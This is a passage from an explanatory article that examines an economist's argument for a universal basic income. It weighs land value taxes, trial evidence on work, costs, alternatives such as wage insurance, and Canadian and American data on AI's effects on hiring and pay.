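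A landlord cannot easily pass such a tax on to tenants. Rents depend on how many people want to live somewhere and how many homes there are, and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. Instead, the tax lowers the price of land. A plot that earns $50,000 a year sells for about $1 million if buyers want a 5% return. If the government takes half of that income, the same buyers will pay only $500,000.

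The drop in price is the main political difficulty, because the people who own land when the tax begins bear the loss, including a family that has just taken out a large mortgage. Marinescu says the tax can leave most households better off, through relief on their income and property taxes. That depends on the rates, the size of any dividend and how much land each household owns. He acknowledges that a government could exempt farms and non-profit organisations, or target luxury properties, the wealthiest owners or investment properties, but each exemption would reduce the revenue.

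As evidence for the land tax, Marinescu wrote in September 2025 that the economist Matt Rognlie had found that capital was taking income from labour only if housing was included. This supports taxing land, but it also suggests that owners of homes and land gained at workers' expense while owners of computers and robots did not, which would weaken his account of automation. Marinescu could reply that technology had pushed up the price of land, though zoning rules and low interest rates can do that as well.

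### Would people stop working?

The podcast's host worried that some recipients would spend their days playing video games. Marinescu answered that more than 16 studies over 50 years, covering over 105,000 people, had found "no meaningful reduction in work". He mentioned exceptions, such as teenagers who stayed in school longer and second earners who stayed home with children.

A large American trial has since found a modest reduction in work. The non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or roughly nine working days a year, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.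 The share of recipients in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

Most recipients kept working, so the host's fear was exaggerated. The results are a bigger problem for Marinescu's hopes about better jobs. The trial tested whether individuals with more money would move to better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality. They also found no significant increase in education or training overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. The trial could not show whether employers would improve bad jobs if everyone had a basic income, because employers had no reason to change their offers for a few scattered recipients.

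A German trial that reported results in 2025 was more encouraging. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid just over 100 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years, and they kept working about 40 hours a week on average. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of an hour or so a week. More recently, pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) quotes a reporter who followed recipients and saw small purchases make a big difference to their lives, which is evidence about well-being rather than work.

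Marinescu's argument does not require people to keep working the same hours. He told the podcast that half the country should be able to choose to work less, and a basic income that brought about Keynes's 15-hour week would reduce work far more than any of these trials did. This drop in work would matter little if machines did most of the work, but otherwise it would reduce the output and tax revenue that pay for the basic income.

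### What would it cost?

Canada has roughly 33 million adults, so paying each of them $24,000 a year would take nearly $800 billion, more than the entire federal budget. Higher taxes would recover much of this, but the government would still have to collect them. A guaranteed basic income would cost much less. In 2021, Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that a national version of Ontario's pilot would cut poverty by almost half. It would cost about $85 billion in 2021–22, rising to $93 billion by 2025–26, before subtracting any tax credits and benefits that the new payment would replace.

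Some AI executives expect the industry's growth to fund a basic income. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Knight (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggests paying for it through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces demand for labour.

Jean (2026), chief economist of the Canadian financial cooperative Desjardins, doubts that AI's productivity gains would fund a basic income. In *Universal Basic Income*, Jean gives four conditions: the gains must be large and lasting, governments must be able to tax them, countries must stop undercutting one another's taxes, and compensating displaced workers must not use up the whole surplus. Companies can move digital capital and profits across borders far more easily than workers can move, so governments have relied heavily on taxing wages. The global minimum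 tax on multinationals is only 15% and has many exceptions, and Jean considers it well below what a basic income would require.

A land value tax avoids much of this problem because owners can't move land to a country with lower taxes, and Canada could tax it without waiting for an international agreement or a surge in productivity. The difficulty is raising enough money. Even Common Wealth Canada's much smaller dividend of $7,500 per adult would require nearly $250 billion a year.

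In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose another tax that is harder to avoid, a surcharge on the use of AI models that the government would collect at the point of sale. Like a value-added tax, it would apply where the customer is. Its revenue would also grow with AI use, which revenue from a land tax might not. But it would make AI more expensive to use, and Marinescu wants businesses to adopt new technology quickly.

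### Would another policy do the same job?

Marinescu's arguments about freedom and retraining don't require the government to pay everyone. Someone who quits a bad job can live as well on an income-tested guarantee as on a universal payment of the same size, if the money arrives promptly. An annual income test could fail because a person who earned well in January may need help in June. Marinescu also values a payment that people receive without having to convince an official that something is wrong with them. His inheritance argument does call for paying everyone, because if everyone owns a share of technology, everyone should receive the dividend, including people who don't need it.

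An income-tested guarantee also suits a government that doesn't know how many jobs AI will replace, because it becomes expensive only if many people lose work. In the three-person country, a guarantee of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned would cost $12,000 at first and $24,000 after the second person lost their job. The universal payment would cost $36,000 in both cases.

Economists at Google DeepMind, the AI company, have compared such policies. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) examine eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. They judge each policy by its effect on people's agency and welfare, its feasibility, and how well it would hold up in different economic conditions. A research paper from the company with the same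 title assesses 24 policies and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. The paper's ratings came from an automated system of several AI agents, so they are a structured judgement rather than evidence from places that tried the policies.

Wage insurance fits Marinescu's truck-driver example more closely. It pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. If it covered half the loss, a driver whose pay fell from $80,000 to $45,000 would receive $17,500 a year, more than Yang's basic income would pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* describes promising evidence that such programs help workers during transitions, and Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* works out the costs of a related scheme for the United States. But wage insurance only helps people who had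 a good job to lose, and Marinescu thinks much of the harm falls on people businesses never hired.

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that societies already know how to support people without jobs, through unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care, and that more productive technology makes these easier to provide. At any given time, most people are too young, too old or too busy caring for others to have a job. The existence of these programs weakens the claim that only a basic income can separate income from employment. They do less for people who want to leave a bad job, since many countries restrict unemployment benefits for those who quit.

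Public ownership could provide the dividend more literally than a tax would. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare a basic income with a public fund that owns shares and with "universal basic capital", in which citizens own the shares themselves. Owners receive dividends wherever a company moves, which helps where mobile profits are hard to tax. They also keep some control, whereas recipients of a basic income depend on the government remaining willing to pay. Trammell and Ho note that rich countries have long supported elderly and disabled people whose labour the market does not value, so this willingness may well last.

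In August 2025, Marinescu shared the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen's suggestion that societies should own the robots instead of taxing them. But someone would first have to pay for the ownership shares. At a 4% annual return, an annual dividend of $12,000 requires $300,000 of capital per person, or about $10 trillion for all Canadian adults. A fund of that size would take decades to build, and people who lost their jobs in the meantime would need tax-funded support.

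## What changed in his argument after ChatGPT, and does white-collar evidence support it?

Marinescu's argument changed less than the technology did. In 2019 he thought AI would speed up a trend that had begun in the 1970s, and most of his examples came from factories and driving. He also talked about office work, but he usually described the threat there as cheaper workers abroad, such as a virtual assistant in the Philippines. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, can do some of that assistant's work.

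He seems to have made few public statements about this in 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His 2023 letter to supporters was about poverty and shared wealth. Other Canadian advocates responded sooner, and by June 2023 the magazine Policy Options (2023) had published a case for basic income that began with the threat to office jobs. The article warned that AI could displace 300 million full-time jobs and cut the work of journalists, accountants and software engineers by at least half.

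In its 2024 profile of Marinescu, the University of Waterloo says automation is rapidly replacing good jobs. Marinescu himself says that automation "has been linked to falling job quality" and that a basic income would help people in transition. The profile doesn't mention AI. In a post in autumn 2025, he expected the gains from AI to be very uneven "even if there isn't rapid and sudden mass job loss".

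In June 2026, the Canadian government published a strategy to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. In Canadian Affairs' *Does AI make the case for a UBI?*, Marinescu said he thought AI hadn't changed the case for a basic income but had "just made it more urgent."

That fits what he believed in 2019. But it means that evidence about AI bears mainly on how urgent basic income is, since his arguments about freedom and inherited technology never depended on that evidence.

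### How AI could weaken workers who keep their jobs

UBI Works makes a more specific claim in an unsigned petition that was on Common Wealth Canada's website by March 2026. It says AI is already taking leverage away from workers, including those it hasn't replaced, and that the harm is also about "who never gets hired in the first place". UBI Works therefore presents a basic income as "leverage before displacement", not as relief afterwards. Marinescu described a similar mechanism in 2019, when he said businesses had learned to expand without hiring as many people.

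Suppose a worker spends $3,000 a month and has saved $12,000, enough for four months without pay. If job seekers in her occupation have a 25% chance of finding work each month, the average search takes four months, so she can just about afford to quit. If the chance drops to 20%, the average search takes five months. She still has her job and salary, but she is in a worse position to ask for a raise. With a basic income of $2,000 a month, her savings would last a year.

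An occupation can also shrink for years before anyone loses a job. The table shows one year in a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, of whom 3,000 retire or leave.

| Positions that employers cut | People who leave | People hired | People laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

When employers cut 2,000 positions, hiring falls by two thirds and nobody is laid off. The drop in hiring hurts people trying to enter the occupation and those already in it who want to change employers.

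UBI Works' claim is harder to refute than a forecast of mass unemployment because it could be true even if most people kept their jobs, but economists can still test it. If it is right, hiring should fall furthest in the occupations where AI can do most of the work, especially for beginners, and pay there should grow more slowly than elsewhere. The claim would be wrong if pay and hiring in those occupations kept up with the rest for several years while businesses adopted AI widely.

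### Pay and hiring in Canada

The Canadian evidence on pay does not support the petition's title, "AI is melting incomes". *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, sorted occupations into three groups by how much of the work AI could do and whether it was more likely to replace the worker or to help. The most replaceable included data entry clerks, accountants and software engineers. Doctors and teachers were among those AI would probably help, and chefs and skilled tradespeople were among the least exposed. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew at similar rates in all three groups, and hourly pay rose by about 5% after inflation in each.

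This comparison could hide some harm, because older kinds of automation may have held back the group least exposed to AI. It is also early, since only about 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services by 2025. Most employers had therefore not yet had the chance to replace workers with AI, as UBI Works fears.

Young workers did worse, but mostly not in a way that points to AI. Employment grew by about 5% among people under 30 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49, and growth within each age group was similar regardless of exposure to AI. Coding was the exception that best fits the petition, because the number of coders under 30 stagnated and nearly all the growth was among those aged 30 to 49.

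Vacancies for junior coders also fell steeply. The table uses Mehdi and Frenette's figures to compare the third quarter of 2025 with the last quarters of 2022 and 2019.

| Type of vacancy | Change since late 2022 | Change since late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, up to three years' experience | −64% | −49% |
| Coding, more experience | −34% | +8% |
| Other jobs, up to three years' experience | −46% | −9% |
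| Other jobs, more experience | −19% | +17% |

Employers advertised unusually many coding jobs in 2021 and 2022, so some of the fall since then could be a return to normal. But junior coding vacancies are now only about half as common as before the pandemic. They may have fallen that far because employers hired so many coders during the boom that they needed few afterwards.

The timing doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause. Junior coding vacancies peaked in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and about 70% of the drop since late 2022 had happened by the third quarter of 2023, when few Canadian businesses used AI. Over the next two years, junior vacancies fell by about a third in both coding and other occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, likewise found that postings in AI-exposed occupations had moved much like those in other fields since mid-2023. Coding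 does seem to differ in that vacancies for experienced people recovered somewhat in those two years while junior ones kept falling. AI therefore better explains why junior coding vacancies have not recovered than why they first fell.

The best Canadian support for the claim about people never hired is the Bank of Canada's *Early signs of AI-driven adjustments in Canada's labour market*, from August 2026. The bank's economists scored each occupation's exposure to AI from 0 to 1 and estimated how exposure affected an unemployed person's chance of finding a job. In 2015–19, that chance was 2.2 percentage points lower for someone from an occupation scoring 1 than for someone from an occupation scoring 0. By 2025 the gap was 13.9 points. No real occupation scores 0 or 1. For people from occupations whose scores differ by 0.2, the gap would have grown from about 0.4 points to 2.8.

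Exposure made almost no difference to the risk of losing or leaving a job in either period. This is the pattern UBI Works describes, in which employers keep the staff they have and job seekers find it harder to get hired. The same thing has happened across the economy. According to the Bank of Canada's *Canada's labour market* (2026), unemployment rose from about 5% in early 2023 to 6.9% in April 2026 while layoffs stayed low, because unemployed people had much more trouble finding work.

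The Bank of Canada calls its results on AI "early signals". It compared 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so part of the gap may have opened before ChatGPT, and immigration and the trade conflict with the United States also affected hiring. Still, the finding is compatible with Statistics Canada's. New hires are a small part of all employment, so hiring can weaken for some time before the total number of jobs in an occupation reflects it. This may have begun to happen. TD Economics, the research department of a Canadian bank, found that employment in the most replaceable occupations grew by about 3.5% over the three years to April 2026, compared with 5.5% overall.

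Employer surveys are of limited use here. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* reports that 89.4% of Canadian businesses that integrated AI in 2025 saw no related change in employment. A company that decided against hiring a graduate could easily give that answer, since it has as many employees as before. Signal49, a Canadian research organisation, mentions in *AI on the Horizon* its own finding that employers are more likely to cut junior roles because of AI.

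TD Economics found that young people's wages in Canada and the United States were growing faster in roles that AI complements, such as health care, than in other roles. That fits Marinescu's expectation of uneven gains better than it fits a general fall in incomes.

### Layoffs and entry-level hiring in the United States

American employers increasingly blame AI when they lay people off. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), an essay from the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of basic income supporters, cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers gave AI as the reason for 38,579 job cuts announced in May 2026, or 40% of that month's total, up from 7% in January. The essay acknowledges that AI can be a convenient excuse for ordinary cost-cutting. The United States gained 172,000 jobs in May, and unemployment stayed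 at 4.3%.

The author also cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found no clear effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations but tentative evidence that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were entering them. Mehdi and Frenette mention other American studies. Some linked generative AI to weaker employment growth among young software developers, and several found little difference between exposed occupations and the rest. So the evidence for harm to beginners is strongest in software, the industry Marinescu's company serves.

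### How much depends on the speed of AI?

UBI Works' claim does not depend on AI replacing whole occupations quickly. In the hypothetical occupation above, employers who cut 2% of positions a year would shut out most beginners, even though the occupation would take decades to disappear. But a slow change would give students time to choose other fields, and most older workers could stay until they retired. If employers cut 5% a year, the cuts would exceed retirements, and experienced people with mortgages and specialised skills would lose their jobs. Speed therefore affects how many people need help at once and how long they have to prepare.

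HRD's *An AI reckoning is coming for your employees. Is Canada ready?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and policy researchers that compared different speeds of AI progress. About 62.6% of American adults now work or are looking for work. The median economist expected this to fall to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. The forecast dropped to 55% if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the researchers attributed about half of the decline to AI, or roughly 10 million people leaving the workforce.

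In that rapid scenario, the economists also expected workers' share of national income to fall from 55.5% to 45%. Most adults would still be in the workforce, but a much larger part of the income would go to owners. This forecast is closer to Marinescu's picture than to mass unemployment, but it assumes that AI improves very fast. If progress is slow, workers' share could fall so little that ordinary taxes and benefits would offset the loss, so Marinescu's argument about pay depends more on the speed of AI progress than his remark about urgency suggests.

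### Do people want a basic income as the answer?

UBI Works writes in its petition that polling shows basic income is Canadians' "#1 choice" for addressing job automation. A policy can rank first in a poll without majority support, and its rank depends on which other options respondents were given.

A January 2026 poll found Canadians more divided. *Defending Jobs in a Trade War* (Nocos and Leichnitz, 2026) reports the poll, which Viewpoints Research conducted for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German social democratic foundation, and the Broadbent Institute, a left-leaning Canadian think tank. The firm surveyed 1,014 people online, in English only and outside Quebec. It described a UBI as a regular, guaranteed payment to all adults to help cover basic living costs, and asked respondents which statement came closest to their view.

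| View of a UBI | Share |
|---|---|
| It could give financial security to pursue the work people want | 23% |
| It could support education, creative work or caregiving | 18% |
| It is appealing, but could reduce motivation to work and cost too much | 28% |
| It is unnecessary, because jobs and existing supports are enough | 8% |
| No clear view, or need more information | 23% |

Overall, 41% chose a favourable statement and 36% a doubtful or opposed one. The favourable share was 51% among people aged 18 to 34 and 34% among those 55 and over. The question did not mention AI or offer other policies, so the result doesn't directly contradict UBI Works. In the same survey, 58% thought AI's effect on jobs would be mostly negative.

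In July 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked American voters about taxing AI companies to pay for different programs. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, expanded unemployment insurance had 70%, and UBI had 59%. The basic income advocate Scott Santens replied that UBI was the only one of the four that would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less. His argument is stronger if AI mainly lowers pay than if it mainly eliminates jobs.

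The share of Canadian workers who feared losing their job to automation rose from 27% in 2023 to 42% in 2025 (Environics Institute, 2025). In a June 2026 poll, most Canadians wanted to tax companies that replace workers with AI (Angus Reid Institute, 2026). Marinescu has been promoting a land tax instead, so public anger about AI may not lead to support for his way of funding a basic income.

### Advocates who would rather not rely on automation

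Some supporters of basic income have long been uneasy about arguments like this. The Basic Income Earth Network essay described Andrew Yang's use of automation to justify a UBI as premature and a distraction from the moral case. People needed to be able to leave an abusive partner, recover from an illness or care for children long before ChatGPT, and they would still need this if the AI boom ended.

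There is also a practical risk that someone who supports a basic income because they expect AI to take their job soon will stop supporting it if they still have the job five years later. Marinescu largely avoided this problem in June 2026 by saying that AI had not changed the case. UBI Works is more exposed because its petition opens by claiming that AI is already melting incomes, which Canadian pay data do not yet support.

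The essay nevertheless concludes that governments should act faster because of AI. Unemployment insurance helps people who have lost a job, so it may not cover a graduate who never got one or a freelancer whose rates have collapsed. Two American non-profits are trying a small program that pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who lost work or pay to AI. If a national program were also limited to people harmed by AI, officials would have to establish why each applicant had not been hired, which even the applicant may not know.

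This is a strong objection to compensating only people whom AI has displaced, but a much weaker one to a guaranteed basic income, which would top up the graduate's income whatever caused the shortfall.
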